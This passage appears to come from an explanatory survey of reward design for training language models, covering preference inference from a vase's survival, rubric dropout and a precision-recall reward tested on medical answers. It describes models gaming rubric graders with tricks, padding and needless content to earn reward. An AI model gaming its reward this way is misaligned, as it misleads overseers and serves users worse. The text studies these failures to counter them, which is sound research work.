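Suppose someone has walked past the vase every day for 30 days. If they didn't care about it and had a 10% chance of knocking it over each day, it would have had only a 4% chance of surviving. If someone who cared would certainly have kept it safe, and the robot started out treating the two possibilities as equally likely, it should now be about 96% confident that people want the vase intact. Unlike comparisons between answers, this method works even when an attribute never varies, because the vase's constant survival is the evidence.

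The inference is much weaker for a vase in a corner where nobody walks, because the vase would have survived anyway. A robot using this method can also mistake what people tolerate for what they want, as with a polluted river that nobody could afford to clean. Shah and co-authors tested the method in small simulated worlds whose workings the robot knew completely. Simulating the past of a real household or online community would be far harder.

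### Hiding criteria and charging for surplus content

Two methods from 2026 try to make rubrics safer without adding a criterion for each missing attribute. Yang and colleagues randomly remove 30–50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies a single criterion no longer earns a reward every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The idea comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a neural network so that it can't depend on any one of them.

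Duplicate criteria can weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria require the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes the whole group at once.

In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science questions. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were removed. The smallest model gained nothing on medical questions when about half were removed, but gained 1.7 points when about 30% were.

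Rubric dropout doesn't address omission, because a quality with no criterion has zero weight in the full rubric and in every reduced version of it. Yang and colleagues show that, before the algorithm standardises the scores, dropout changes only the scale of the average training signal. Dropout can make the model rely less on tricks that fool the grader, and may protect an omitted quality by accident if one of those tricks damaged it.

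Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, do address part of the problem. They regard the ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, and add a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Each criterion has one point of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it. A grader adds up each sentence's credit and sets a threshold for counting it as necessary. If three sentences repeat the same advice, each gets only a third of a point for it. The reward combines precision P and recall R:

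(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

Here β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The answer about the feverish baby earned full marks despite recommending a needless scan. If only 8 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct, its precision is 0.4, and with β = 1 its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.57. Even without a criterion against scans, cutting 10 of the surplus sentences, including the one recommending the scan, raises the reward to 0.89.

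Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare the results with the original model's answers:

| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length (characters) | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
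| Rubric plus criteria from comparing answers | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 |
| Precision and recall (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

Adding "be necessary" and "be correct" to the list barely helped, since the model could make up for failing those two criteria by meeting others. Checking each sentence penalised padding throughout the answer. The judge's instructions favoured short, accurate answers, but the improvement persisted with different instructions. Besides the precision formula, a reward based on an overall comparison with the original model's answer also worked. It took coverage, necessity and correctness into account and achieved 65.4%.

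The grader's necessity scores are less reliable than its correctness scores, correlating at only 0.53 with the judgements of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. Dividing credit among sentences seems to help, because the researchers could delete about 40% of the sentences in a sample of answers, starting with those marked unnecessary, and lose almost no recall.

A more basic limitation is that a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a listed criterion. The method can therefore discourage harmful or useless additions that nobody foresaw, but it also discourages useful ones. If the rubric for the feverish baby doesn't mention seizures, a sentence telling the parents to call an ambulance for a seizure lowers the answer's precision, so training favours leaving it out.
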